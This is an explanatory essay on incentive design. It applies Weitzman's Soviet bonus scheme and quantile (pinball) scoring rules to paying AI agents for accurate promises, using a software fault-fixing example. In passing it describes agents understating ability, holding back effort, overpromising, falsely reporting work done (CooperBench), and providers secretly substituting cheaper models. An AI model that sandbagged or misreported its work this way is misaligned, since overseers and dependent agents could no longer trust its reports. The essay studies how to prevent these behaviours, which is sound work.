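# Paying AI agents for promises that are both ambitious and achievable

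## What goes wrong when agents are paid for meeting targets or for making promises

Economists call the party that assigns work and sets the pay a principal, and the party that does the work an agent. A principal often needs both good work and an accurate statement beforehand of how much work will come. Most simple pay rules secure at best one of these. In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a rule for its state enterprises that aimed at both. Each enterprise chose its own production target. It earned a set amount for each unit of the target and a smaller amount for each unit beyond it, and it lost more than either amount for each unit it fell short. The rule is called the Weitzman scheme after Martin Weitzman, whose *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) worked out the mathematics. Statisticians study the same kind of problem in the general theory of proper scoring rules, which concerns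 how to pay a forecaster so that honest forecasts earn the most.

The agent could be an AI agent instead of a factory manager. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose a software company has a list of 100 known faults in its product and asks an AI agent on Monday how many it will fix by Friday. The agent privately expects to fix about 70. Its answer is its promise, ŷ, and the number of repairs that pass the company's tests on Friday is the result, y. Before Friday, others act on the promise. A release manager chooses a launch date, testers keep hours free, and a second AI agent starts writing code that depends on the parts the first has promised to repair. The sums of money below are invented, and only their proportions matter.

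### Three simple rules

Paying an agent for beating a target rewards it for giving a low estimate. If the company sets the target at the agent's own estimate and pays $10 for every fault fixed beyond it, an agent that estimates 70 and fixes 70 earns nothing, while one that estimates 40 and fixes 70 earns $300. A deduction for missing the target strengthens the incentive to estimate low, because a low target is also easier to meet. Weitzman writes that in a planned economy this leads managers to try to convince their superiors that little is possible, planners to hire expert assessors to find out otherwise, and both sides to bicker over the standard.

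Private companies have the same problem. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) follows one corporation's budget from May to November. The division heads submit forecasts that they are very likely to reach, set just high enough not to infuriate the chief executive. The chief executive demands more, and the better negotiators get smaller increases. Over five years, the only planned figure the company ever hit was net income, which determined the bonuses. Revenues and expenses were off by at least 10%. Superiors who know that forecasts run low inflate their own demands to compensate, so nobody at any level has a reason to estimate accurately. Although this incentive is hard to dispute, Jensen's evidence is mostly cases from the press and from companies he knew, and he concedes that no good estimate of the total cost exists.

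The company might try the opposite and pay for ambition, at $10 for every fault the agent promises to fix. The agent then promises 100 and collects $1,000, however many it fixes by Friday. A small penalty, such as deducting $5 for each promised fault that remains on Friday, does not solve the problem. Each extra promise, up to 100, still adds $10 and loses at most $5, so an agent that can fix only 70 faults earns $700 by promising 70 and $850 by promising 100. Exaggerating loses money only if the deduction per missed fault exceeds the pay per promised fault. With a $15 deduction, promising 100 earns the same agent $550.

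The remaining option is an ordinary piece rate of $10 for every fault fixed. Seventy repairs earn $700 whether Monday's answer was 20, 70 or 100, so the agent has no reason to lie. Jensen recommends this kind of pay, which rises in proportion to results and involves no target, and expects that managers who come to trust it will give their superiors unbiased forecasts. But the piece rate also gives the agent no reason to be careful, because it pays nothing for the time spent reading through the fault list before answering. Any small side motive, such as looking capable or getting a larger share of the computing budget, can then change the answer. Jensen reports a related experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, in which people who had narrowly missed a goal overstated their performance 34.8% of the time even though no money was at stake, compared with 14.8% among people told only to do their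 best. (With money at stake it was 48%.) The experiment bears on forecasts only indirectly, since these were false reports of results, but it does suggest that a statement isn't necessarily reliable just because no money depends on it.

### Why ask for a promise at all

Weitzman also considers the piece rate, and accepts it when nobody needs to coordinate. He objects that planning exists because people do need to coordinate. If one factory makes parts for another, the second must know roughly what to expect, and in such cases "too little can be a disaster, and too much is practically worthless".

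He distinguishes the value of a unit promised in advance, the value of an unexpected extra unit, and the cost of a promised unit that fails to arrive. In the software case, suppose a fault fixed as promised is worth $100 to the company. A fault fixed without notice is worth only $30, because no tester has time for it before the launch. A promised repair that never comes costs $250, because the second agent's code depends on it and someone has to rework that code. If the agent fixes exactly 70 faults, the value of its week still depends on what it promised on Monday. With a promise of 60, the week is worth $6,300, of which $6,000 comes from the promised repairs and $300 from the ten extra ones. With a promise of 70, it is worth $7,000. With a promise of 80, the company counts on $8,000 but loses $2,500 because ten repairs are missing, which leaves $5,500.

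The argument holds only when the three amounts differ. If all three were $100, the week would be worth $7,000 regardless of the promise, and the company could pay per repair and ignore Monday's answer. Weitzman expects the cost of a shortfall to be highest for raw materials and basic parts early in the chain of production, because the loss multiplies at later stages. A software library that every other program uses is in a similar position.

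In one of Jensen's cases, a regional sales chief at a large drinks company forecast far too little demand for the quarter so that he could easily exceed the figure. The operations staff believed him and stocked accordingly, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product over the holidays.

AI agents now depend on one another's statements in much the same way. *AECP* (2026), a proposal for how coding agents should communicate, describes systems that split programming work among several agents because a single agent has too much to keep track of and takes too long. In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues gave pairs of agents related features to build in separate copies of the same program. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at a stated place in the code and later reported it as done. Its partner, which could not see the other copy, built on it. When the researchers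 merged the two copies, the check was missing. They read through 50 failed runs and attributed 32% of them to promises that an agent did not keep. The sample is small and the models date from 2025, but the loss is the kind Weitzman had in mind. *GenCoord* (2026) offers some evidence for the benefit as well. Its agents, acting in a shared environment, completed more tasks when they could state several steps of their own and their partner's work as commitments.

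### Understating ability and holding back

Target pay goes wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. In one, which Weitzman calls the static problem, the agent tries to get an easier target now by understating what it can do. If the software agent expects to fix 70 faults and promises 50, the difference of 20 is its slack. This problem arises even if the agent and the company never deal with each other again.

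The dynamic problem distorts what the agent does. Planners tend to base the next target on the latest result, so a good result today means a harder target tomorrow. An agent that has promised 50 repairs this week may therefore stop at 52 with two days left, because 70 would become next week's minimum. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Jensen gives the example of a manager who could raise performance by 10% with extra effort, but would have to keep up that effort every year to hold the gain. If this year's result becomes next year's baseline, the manager gets extra pay only for the first year.

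Weitzman thought the static problem was probably more important than the dynamic one. The Soviet reform addressed the static problem directly but only eased the dynamic problem, by fixing the pay coefficients for five years at a time. Weitzman left the dynamic problem out of his formal analysis because he thought it was too messy.

### Quantiles, scoring rules and hidden effort

The agent does not know on Monday exactly how many faults it will fix, so it chooses its promise from a range of possible results. A quantile identifies a point in that range. Suppose that in 100 comparable weeks the agent would fix fewer than 60 faults in 20 of them and 60 or more in the other 80. Then 60 is the 20% quantile of its results, and a promise of 60 has a reliability of 80%. The median is the 50% quantile, which the result is as likely to exceed as to miss. The agent can't fully answer "How many will you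 fix?" until the company decides how reliable an answer it needs. Weitzman's central finding is that the principal can use the pay coefficients to choose which quantile is the agent's best promise under his scheme.

A proper scoring rule pays for forecasts so that a forecaster earns the most on average by reporting what it believes. Suppose an agent believes it has a 70% chance of fixing a fault. The company asks for the probability and deducts the square of the error from the agent's payment, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average deduction is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if the agent answers 70%, and 0.25 if it answers 50% or 90%. If the company deducted the plain error instead, the average deduction would be 0.42 for the honest answer and only 0.30 for an answer of 100%, so the agent would do best to claim certainty.

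A proper scoring rule gives an agent a reason to report what it believes, but the belief may still be wrong. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) used one such rule, the Brier score (squared error), to grade six language models on how well they predicted their own success at repairing real software faults. One, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, estimated its chance of success at 92.9% on average but succeeded 80.6% of the time.

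A separate difficulty is that the company cannot see how much effort the agent makes. If it counts 55 repairs on Friday, it cannot tell from the count whether the faults were unusually hard or the agent gave up early on the difficult ones. Economists call the resulting temptation to slack off moral hazard. Honest promises do not remove it, because an agent that intends to work at half effort can truthfully promise 35 repairs and deliver 35.

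In commercial AI, the firm that runs the agent often makes the hidden choice. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, study a provider that can secretly send a customer's requests to a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, also let the provider choose how much computation to use on each request. In both papers, the customer sees only the quality of the responses.

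Paying per success does not always remove the incentive to run a weaker model. Velasevic and colleagues consider a customer who leaves after the first success. The provider collects one payment whichever model it runs, so it profits most from the model that reaches that success at the lowest cost. In the benchmark data they use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run. Getting a first success from Sonnet therefore costs a little over a third as much, on average.

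### What it means to pay an AI agent

Paying an agent can mean rewarding it in training. In reinforcement learning, a training program lets a model attempt a task, computes a number called the reward from what happened, and adjusts the model so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more frequent. The program can compute the reward with a payment rule by applying the rule's formula to the promise and the result at the end of each episode, meaning one run of the agent. No money changes hands, and nobody has to explain the rule to the agent, because training pushes the model towards whatever the formula rewards. A reward for the promise alone would therefore tend to produce a model that always promises 100. Khatua and colleagues list rewards for coordination among the training methods they would like to see, but they give no formula.

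Payment can also be an instruction in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested lines such as "I'm going to tip $1000 for a perfect response!" on models of that time. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that neither tips nor threats made a meaningful difference on hard academic benchmarks. The tips were vague offers for general quality, so these experiments don't settle whether a precise payment rule would change what an agent promises. A prompt that states exactly what a shortfall costs and what a surplus is worth also gives the agent information about which errors the principal minds most, and that could change its promise even if the imaginary money has no effect.

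Finally, real money can go to the firm that runs the agent. Sreenivas and Larson describe payment per token, the small unit of text that providers use to meter computation, as the current standard, and point out that it rewards long-winded output. Some vendors have begun to charge for results. According to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*, Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, bills only for cases that its AI resolves, and another of its AI models judges which cases count. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* describes a similar option for some of OpenAI's major customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) adds that The Information's account rests on one unnamed source. It also relays a warning from the payments company Stripe that customers may dispute whether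 the software caused the result.

When a customer pays a vendor for each case its AI agent resolves, the payment influences the agent only through the vendor's decisions about which model to run, how to train it and what to put in its prompt. The charge is also a piece rate, so it rewards the vendor for resolving cases but not for telling the customer how many support staff the customer will still need next month.

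## Writing the payment rule for a promised amount

A customer who wants a forecast as well as resolved cases needs a rule that pays for both. The Soviet rule of 1971 did so in three stages, which Weitzman reconstructed mainly from the journal *Ekonomicheskaya Gazeta*. His basic model assumes that the enterprise can predict its output but not influence it. This keeps the mathematics short but leaves out effort, which matters because an agent may work harder to keep a promise it would otherwise miss.

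### The Soviet procedure

In the first stage, the planners gave the enterprise a tentative target, ȳ, and a tentative bonus, B̄, for meeting it. The target could be for the value of output, the profit rate or labour productivity. The planners also announced three coefficients, α, β and γ.

In the second stage, the enterprise replaced the tentative target with one of its own, ŷ, which could be higher or lower. The lecture slides *The Socialist Economic System* give the Russian name for this step as *vstrechnye plany*, or counter-planning. The planned bonus changed along with the target:

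B̂ = B̄ + β(ŷ − ȳ)

In the third stage, the enterprise produced an amount y and received its actual bonus:

B = B̂ + α(y − ŷ) if y is at least ŷ

B = B̂ − γ(ŷ − y) if y is less than ŷ

The three coefficients must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. The published Soviet standards required α to be at least 30% below β and γ to be at least 30% above β.

Suppose the software company adopts this rule for the AI agent that repairs faults, with α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 3. The bonus is in points, which could be dollars or units of reward in training. On Monday the company proposes a tentative target of 50 repairs and a tentative bonus of 50 points. The agent raises the target to 68, so its planned bonus rises to 68 points. If the agent fixes 90 faults by Friday, it receives 68 + 0.5 × 22 = 79 points. If it fixes 62, it receives 68 − 3 × 6 = 50 points.

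The tentative figures affect how much the agent earns but not what it should promise. The planned bonus equals βŷ plus a fixed sum, B̄ − βȳ, which the agent can no longer change by the second stage. Here that sum is 50 − 1 × 50 = 0. If the company had proposed 70 repairs for the same 50 points, every possible payment would be 20 points lower, but the promises would rank the same. An enterprise therefore still has a reason to plead for a low tentative target before the planners announce it, because a lower target raises the fixed sum, but it gains nothing by claiming it can do little after the announcement.

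### When the agent knows what it will deliver

If the agent is certain that it will fix exactly 80 faults, it earns 80 points if it promises 80, 75 points (70 + 0.5 × 10) if it promises 70, and 60 points (90 − 3 × 10) if it promises 90.

The same holds whenever α < β < γ. If an agent leaves out a unit it will deliver, it gives up β and gets back only α. If it promises a unit it won't deliver, it collects β and then loses γ. The agent loses money either way, so it earns the most by promising exactly what it will deliver.

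The agent would lose nothing by understating if α were equal to β, and would profit from exaggerating if γ were below β, as it did with the $5 deduction. Requiring α to be above zero ensures that a repair beyond the promise still earns something, which matters once the agent can decide when to stop working, but it does not encourage honesty.

### The best promise when the result is uncertain

Now suppose that on Monday, after looking at the list, the agent considers every result between 60 and 100 repairs equally likely, which makes the average 80. (Treating repairs as divisible avoids some rounding.) For simplicity, assume the agent cares only about its average pay, so it would accept any gamble that raises that average.

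It can find its best promise by asking what one more promised repair would do to its pay. If the result turns out high enough to cover the extra repair, the agent earns β for it instead of the α it would have earned for an unpromised one, a gain of β − α. If the result turns out too low, the agent earns β and loses γ, a net loss of γ − β. Let p be the reliability of the promise, the probability that the result will reach it. On average, the extra repair then changes the agent's pay by

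p(β − α) − (1 − p)(γ − β)

With the coefficients in the example, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 2. At a promise of 60, which the agent is sure to reach, promising slightly more adds half a point per repair. At a promise of 80, which it reaches half the time, promising more adds 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75 points per repair, so the agent has already gone too far. It should stop where the average change is zero. Setting the expression to zero and collecting the terms in p gives p(γ − α) = γ − β, or

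p = (γ − β)/(γ − α)

This is Weitzman's central formula. In the example, p is 2/2.5, or 80%. The agent's best promise is therefore 68 faults, because 32 of the 40 equally likely units between 60 and 100 lie above 68, so it will fix at least that many 80% of the time. The chance of keeping the promise falls as the promise rises, so raising it increases the agent's pay on average up to 68 and reduces it after that.

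Weitzman reaches the same formula with calculus. Writing F for the fixed sum and f(y) for the probability density of the results, the average bonus is

F + βŷ − γ∫(ŷ − y)f(y)dy + α∫(y − ŷ)f(y)dy

where the first integral covers results below the promise and the second covers results above it. Its derivative with respect to ŷ is β − γ(1 − p) − αp. Moving the boundary between the two integrals adds nothing, because the surplus and the shortfall are both zero when the result equals the promise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula again.

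The table compares several promises. The surplus and shortfall are averages over all weeks, including those in which they are zero.

| Promise | Reliability | Average surplus | Average shortfall | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| 68 | 80% | 12.8 | 0.8 | 72 |
| 80 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 67.5 |
| 90 | 25% | 1.25 | 11.25 | 56.9 |

For the promise of 68, the average pay is 68 + 0.5 × 12.8 − 3 × 0.8 = 72. For any promise ŷ between 60 and 100, the average is 72 − (ŷ − 68)²/32. A promise of 72 loses only half a point on average, while a promise of 90 loses about 15. The scheme punishes large misstatements much more than small ones, so an agent with even a slight side motive for looking capable might well add two or three repairs to its promise.

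The three coefficients affect the best promise only through the reliability they imply, and different sets of coefficients can imply the same reliability. If α is as far below β as γ is above it, the reliability is 50% and the best promise is the median. Planners who used exactly the 30% margins in the Soviet standards would therefore have been asking for medians.

Weitzman also applies the scheme to costs, by setting y to minus the cost. In his example, the US government hires a firm to build and run a pilot breeder reactor, mainly to find out whether such a reactor works and how much it costs. The government would like a good estimate early, but a firm that must bear part of any overrun has a reason to misstate its first estimate. An AI agent could promise how many hours of computing a job will take. If every figure from 60 to 100 hours is equally likely and the coefficients stay the same,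 its best promise is 92 hours, and it has an 80% chance of finishing within that time. The fixed sum then has to be large, because the rest of the formula now reduces the agent's pay.

### A piece rate plus a penalty for forecast error

Some algebra shows why the scheme works. When the result is above the promise, the bonus is F + βŷ + α(y − ŷ). The promise equals the result minus the surplus, so βŷ can be written as βy − β(y − ŷ), and the bonus becomes

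F + βy − (β − α)(y − ŷ)

When the result is below the promise, the promise equals the result plus the shortfall. The bonus, F + βŷ − γ(ŷ − y), becomes

F + βy − (γ − β)(ŷ − y)

In both cases the agent receives the fixed sum and a piece rate of β for each unit it delivers. The scheme then deducts a penalty for the error in its promise: β − α for each unit of surplus and γ − β for each unit of shortfall. In the example, the agent earns one point per repair, loses half a point for each repair it made beyond its promise, and loses two points for each repair it promised but didn't make.

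Hildebrandt (1976), in *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models*, derived this version from Weitzman's formulas and recognised it as a standard inventory problem. A shopkeeper has to order stock before knowing the demand. Each unsold item costs money to keep, and each item short loses a sale. The promise corresponds to the stock and the result to the demand. The shopkeeper should add items to the order until the expected loss from the next one going unsold equals the expected loss from not having it. For the software agent, that point is a promise of 68, where a 20% chance of losing two points and an 80% chance of losing half a point both give an expected loss of 0.4 points.

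Statisticians know this charge for error as the pinball loss. It weighs errors on the two sides of a forecast differently, and the weights depend on a chosen quantile, τ. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) gives it in a form that, in the notation used here, is

pinball loss = τ(y − ŷ) if y is at least ŷ

pinball loss = (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) if y is less than ŷ

To match this with the Soviet rule, let τ = (β − α)/(γ − α). Then 1 − τ = (γ − β)/(γ − α), and multiplying the two weights by γ − α gives β − α and γ − β, the two charges above. The whole scheme therefore fits on one line:

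B = F + βy − (γ − α) × pinball loss at quantile τ

With the example's coefficients, τ is 0.5/2.5, or 20%. If the agent promises 68 and fixes 90 faults, the pinball loss is 0.2 × 22 = 4.4, and its pay is 90 − 2.5 × 4.4 = 79 points. If it fixes 62, the loss is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and its pay is 62 − 2.5 × 4.8 = 50 points. The original formulas give the same pay in both cases.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) gives the standard finding that the pinball loss is smallest on average when the forecast is the chosen quantile. He also notes that adding an amount that depends only on the actual result does not change the best forecast. Neither the fixed sum nor the piece rate depends on the promise, so the agent can ignore both when it decides what to promise. It minimises its average pinball loss by promising its 20% quantile, which is again 68, with a reliability of 80%.

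A proper scoring rule in the strict sense grades a whole probability distribution. Meteorologists first used such rules to grade probability forecasts, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and economists use them to find out what people believe. Gneiting shows how to make a proper scoring rule out of the pinball loss. The agent would report a probability for every possible number of repairs, and the company would calculate the 20% quantile of that report and apply the pinball loss to it. Reporting its real beliefs would then be one of the agent's best options, but any other distribution with the same 20% quantile would earn the same.

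Other schemes have the same property. *Eliciting Production Possibilities from a Well-Informed Manager* (Thomson, 1978) considers a planner who has chosen a probability and wants to know the corresponding level of output. It describes every bonus scheme under which the manager does best by answering correctly. In the general form, which Gneiting credits to Thomson and a later author, Saerens, the payer can apply the same increasing function to the promise and the result before calculating the pinball loss. With a logarithm, for example, delivering 10 units after promising 20 costs the agent as much as delivering 100 after promising 200. The software agent's best promise would still be 68. Weitzman's scheme is the simplest case, in which every unit of error in the same direction costs the same amount.

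The charge for error also gives the agent a reason to prepare before it makes a promise, which a plain piece rate does not. If the agent knew on Monday exactly how many faults it would fix, it would promise that number every week and earn 80 points on average. Because it does not know, it averages 72. Suppose an hour spent reading the fault list would tell it whether the result will be in the lower half of the range, from 60 to 80, or in the upper half. It would then promise 64 in bad weeks and 84 in good ones, and its average pay would rise to 76, although it would fix no more faults. It should spend the hour if that costs it less than four points. The company also gets a better forecast, because the promise now varies with the difficulty of the week.

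### What a truthful promise reveals

Under these coefficients, an agent that expects to fix 80 faults on average is being completely truthful when it promises 68, though it may seem to be understating what it can do. The scheme in effect rewards promising the number that the agent will reach 80% of the time, so an agent that promised 80 would be exaggerating. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) makes the general point that anyone who asks for a particular feature of a distribution should grade the answer with a scoring function suited to that feature.

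Slack should therefore include only the part of the gap between the average result and the promise that exceeds the margin of safety the company has paid for. If the agent in the example promises 60 repairs, the eight between 60 and 68 are understatement, and the other twelve, between 68 and the average of 80, are the margin of safety. A company that raised every promise to the agent's average would lose that margin and be short of repairs half the time.

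Gneiting uses a simulation to show that scores can mislead badly when the grading doesn't match the question. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. One knows the process that generates the prices and always reports the true mean. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The pessimist's average absolute error is 0.96, slightly lower than the expert's 0.97. Absolute error is twice the pinball loss for the median, so it rewards reporting the median, but the expert reported the mean, which is more than twice the median in this simulation. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median scores 0.86.

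Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number should either disclose the scoring function in advance or name the feature of the distribution they want. For the software company, that means telling the agent the three coefficients or asking for the number of repairs it will reach with 80% probability. Doing both would be safer. If the company asks "How many do you expect to fix?" and then pays by Weitzman's formula, an agent that takes the question literally will answer 80 and lose 4.5 points on average. The release manager also needs to know that an agent that promises 68 repairs will usually complete more, exceeding the promise by 16 on average in the weeks when it keeps it.

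No choice of coefficients makes the mean the agent's best promise for every distribution of results. With the even spread from 60 to 100, the median and the mean are both 80, so a company could obtain the mean by asking for the median. With a lopsided distribution the two differ, and a company that wants the mean needs a different penalty, such as one based on the squared error.

A quantile also doesn't measure how bad the bad weeks are. Suppose a second agent has the same prospects as the first in four weeks out of five, when it fixes between 68 and 100 faults. In the fifth it often gets stuck, and any result from 0 to 68 is equally likely. It should also promise 68, and it will keep that promise 80% of the time, as the first agent does. But when the first agent breaks its promise it is four repairs short on average, while the second is 34 short. The second agent earns only 54 points a week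 on average, so the company will eventually notice the difference in its accounts, but it can't see the difference in Monday's promises. The company also can't ask for the average result in the worst fifth of weeks and pay for an honest answer. Gneiting proves that no scoring function can elicit this average, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, when the forecaster reports only that number.

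All of this assumes that the agent cares only about its average pay. Weitzman shows that a risk-averse agent, for which an extra point is worth less the more it already has, will promise less than the formula implies. If the principal doesn't know how risk-averse the agent is, it can conclude only that the reliability is at least (γ − β)/(γ − α). The effect can be small. If the software agent values pay logarithmically, its best promise falls from 68 to about 66.4, and the reliability rises from 80% to 84%. A principal that knows the agent's attitude to risk can adjust the payment rule to allow for it. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies which rules keep honest probability forecasts optimal in that case.

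## Setting the rewards and penalties for over- and under-promising

The company must choose α, β and γ before an agent can work out its best promise. It can derive these coefficients from what repairs are worth to it, or it can decide how reliable promises should be and choose coefficients that produce that reliability.

### Starting from what a repair is worth

Weitzman advises the principal to make β proportional to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ to the cost of a promised unit that doesn't arrive. For the software company, these amounts were $100, $30 and $250, which imply a reliability of (250 − 100)/(250 − 30), or about 68%. An agent that considers every result from 60 to 100 repairs equally likely should promise about 73.

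That promise is also the best one for the company. Apart from the fixed sum, the agent's pay is a constant fraction of the value of its week's work to the company, so the same promise maximises both. Before paying the agent, the company gains an average of $7,045 a week if the agent promises 73, $6,984 if it promises 68, and $6,900 if it promises 80.

A company can easily set the penalty too low. When a promised repair doesn't arrive, the company pays $150 for rework and loses the $100 it had counted on. The agent has already earned β for promising that repair, so γ has to cover both amounts. If the company bases γ on the rework alone, the reliability falls to 42% and the agent promises 83 repairs. On average, the company makes about $310 a week less than it would with the best promise.

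The company could pay only 30 cents, $1 and $2.50, in the same proportions as before, and still get a promise of 73. But the size of the payments matters once the agent can influence its results. If the agent earns only $1 for a repair worth $100, it has no reason to spend $2 on the computing needed to make it. Weitzman therefore says that the coefficients should equal the full values when effort matters. The company would then pay out everything the repairs are worth, so the fixed sum has to be negative. If the company charges the vendor that runs the agent $6,500 a week, the vendor keeps about $545 on average, before its own costs, but loses more than $2,400 in a week when the agent promises 73 repairs and makes only 60.

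Hildebrandt's analysis of US government contracts suggests a way to reduce this exposure. If the company pays a percentage of the vendor's costs, it can cut all three coefficients by the same percentage. If it paid 80% of the computing bill, for example, the coefficients would fall to $6, $20 and $50. The vendor would then receive a fifth of the benefit and bear a fifth of the cost, so it would make the same choices as before. This works only for costs that the company can verify.

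*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) gives a reason to pay less than the full value. In its model, a planner doesn't know how productive a firm is, and each rouble the planner pays costs society more than a rouble. The planner has to pay enough to keep an unproductive firm running, but a productive firm paid at the same rate makes a profit. Raising the rate increases both output and that profit. The paper shows that the best fixed rate per unit is lower than the value of a unit, even after allowing for the extra cost of the money. The argument matters to a company that cares how much its vendor earns, as most do.

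### Starting from the reliability

The company may find it hard to price a missing repair but easy to say how often the release manager can tolerate a broken promise. It can then choose α, β and a reliability p, and solve Weitzman's formula for the penalty:

γ = β + (β − α) × p/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the agent keeps its promise. When p is 80%, the odds are four to one, so the charge for each missing unit, γ − β, must be four times the charge for each unpromised unit, β − α. When p is 95%, it must be 19 times as large. The table sets β at 1 and gives the penalty for two values of α.

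| Reliability | γ if α = 0.7 | γ if α = 0.5 | Best promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 80 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 3 | 68 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 5.5 | 64 |
| 95% | 6.7 | 10.5 | 62 |

The 1.3 in the first row corresponds to the Soviet norm with margins of exactly 30%. But the published standards set only minimum margins, which allowed almost any reliability. With γ at 1.3 and α close to zero, an enterprise would do best to make a promise it had only a 23% chance of keeping, while a very high γ would lead it to promise only what it was almost certain to deliver. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the coefficients.

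When a company chooses how reliable a promise should be, it also implicitly sets a cost for a missing repair. If a promised repair is worth $100 and an extra one $30, asking for 80% reliability makes sense when a missing repair costs $380, and asking for 95% makes sense when it costs $1,430. If the true cost is $250, a company that asks for 95% gets a promise of 62 repairs and loses about $316 a week on average, because so many of its repairs arrive when no tester is free to check them.

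### What each coefficient changes

With α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 3, the agent promises 68 repairs. If the company raises α to 0.8, the promise falls to about 64, because the agent gives up little by leaving repairs out of its promise. Raising γ to 5 also lowers the promise to about 64. Raising β to 1.5 increases the promise to 76, which the agent keeps only 60% of the time.

A company that wants harder work can add the same amount to all three coefficients. Raising β alone would also make the agent's promises riskier. Raising each coefficient by 1, to 1.5, 2 and 4, gives the agent one more point per repair without changing the penalties for error or its promise.

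Hildebrandt's results support treating β as the coefficient for effort. In his model, the agent decides how much to spend before it knows how lucky it will be, and luck changes output by the same amount however much it spends. The agent keeps spending until β times the extra output from the last dollar equals the share of that dollar it pays itself. The other two coefficients don't affect this decision because the agent can raise its promise in step with its expected result, earning β on each extra unit without changing its risk of error.

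The difference between γ and α determines how many points an agent loses by promising too much or too little. Coefficients of 0.9, 1 and 1.4 give a reliability of 80%, and so do 0.5, 1 and 3, but an agent that promises 80 repairs instead of 68 loses an average of 0.9 points under the first set and 4.5 under the second. Suppose looking capable is worth a tenth of a point to the agent for every repair it promises. It will overstate by 1.6 repairs when γ − α is 2.5, and by eight when γ − α is 0.5. The company should therefore keep γ and α far apart if it suspects that the agent has other reasons for promising a lot or a little.

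Raising γ has a limited effect when the agent can make up a shortfall. Weitzman supposes that extra effort can always produce another unit at a constant cost. If that cost is two points per repair and γ is three, the agent makes up every missing repair instead of taking the penalty. The cost of two points replaces γ in the formula, so the agent promises about 73 repairs and always delivers them, and raising γ from 3 to 10 would not change this.

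More realistically, each further repair takes more effort than the last. *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems* (Wang, 1993) describes Miller and Thornton's analysis of this case. After a moderately bad start, the manager works just hard enough to reach the target. After a very bad start, he falls short, because producing the last missing units would take more effort than avoiding the penalty is worth to him. In a very good period, he exceeds the target. Miller and Thornton conclude that the scheme still gives managers a reason to reveal what they expect to produce, although that expectation now includes the effort they plan to make.

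### Agents that dislike risk

The agent with logarithmic preferences promised 66.4 repairs instead of 68 because each point matters most to it in bad weeks, when its pay is low. Promising one more repair lowers its pay by two points in those weeks and raises it by only half a point in good weeks.

The fixed sum also affects what a cautious agent promises. If the agent has another 200 points of income every week, a bad result matters little to it, so it promises about 67.5. If the company instead deducts 50 points from every payment, the agent could end up with almost nothing, so it promises only 63.2, with a reliability of 92%. The company's tentative target and bonus therefore influence a cautious agent, but not one that cares only about average pay.

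Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model: Comment*, extended the one-period model to risk-averse firms, to a more general account of effort, and to firms with several objectives. Ekern (1979), in an article with the same title, found that a risk-averse firm's response to a change in the coefficients depends on how its risk aversion varies with its income. Raising β, for example, makes promising more attractive, but it also makes the agent richer, and agents differ in how much more risk they will take as they get richer. The simple predictions about each coefficient are therefore most reliable for an agent that cares only about its average pay.

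If the company knows how cautious the agent is, it can compensate by reducing the penalty. For the agent with logarithmic preferences and no other income, lowering γ from 3 to about 2.5 brings the promise back to 68. Wang describes another approach, by Leeman, in which the reward per unit rises with volume to make up for the risk of a penalty. This also requires the planner to judge correctly how much compensation the manager needs. A company that doesn't know the agent's attitude to risk can still track how often the agent keeps its promises. If the agent keeps 95% of them under coefficients designed for 80%, it may be cautious, or it may be underestimating itself.

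### When the penalty has a limit

Many contracts don't allow pay to fall below a minimum. Suppose the company is sure of getting 60 repairs and pays nothing for them, so an agent that promises ŷ repairs and makes exactly that many earns ŷ − 60 points. The coefficients are again 0.5, 1 and 3, and the agent cares only about its average pay. With no minimum, it still promises 68 and earns 12 points on average. If it then makes only 60 repairs, it owes the company 16 points.

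Now suppose the agent's pay can't fall below zero. If it promises 80, its planned bonus is 20 points, and a shortfall of seven repairs wipes that out. Missing another ten costs it nothing. For any promise between 60 and 100, its average pay becomes

10 + (ŷ − 60)/2 − 7(ŷ − 60)²/480

which is highest at a promise of about 77.

| Promise | Reliability | Average pay without a minimum | Average pay with a minimum of zero |
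|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 68 | 80% | 12 | 13.1 |
| 77.1 | 57% | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| 90 | 25% | −3.1 | 11.9 |

The company designed the coefficients for 80% reliability but gets 57%, and the average shortfall rises from 0.8 repairs to 3.7. A training program that replaces negative rewards with zero would have the same effect on an AI agent, because the agent's worst failures would then earn the same reward as its moderate ones.

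A steeper penalty helps little. With γ at 10, the agent promises 74, and even an unlimited penalty per repair leaves the promise at 73 and reliability at 67%. The agent can't lose more than its planned bonus, and a higher γ only makes it lose that bonus sooner.

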